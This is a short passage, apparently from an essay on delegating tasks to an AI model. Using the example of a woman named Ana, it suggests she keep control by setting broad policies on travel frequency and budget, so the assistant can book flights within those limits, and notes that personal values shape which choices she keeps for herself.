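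Ana might keep more control by answering fewer, larger questions. Instead of approving every flight home, she could decide how often she wants to see her parents and how much to spend, and reconsider if her father falls ill. The assistant could then book the flights without asking. What she can safely leave to it depends on what she cares about as well as the type of task. She doesn't mind who picks her soap, but someone who boycotts a manufacturer might want to make that choice personally.
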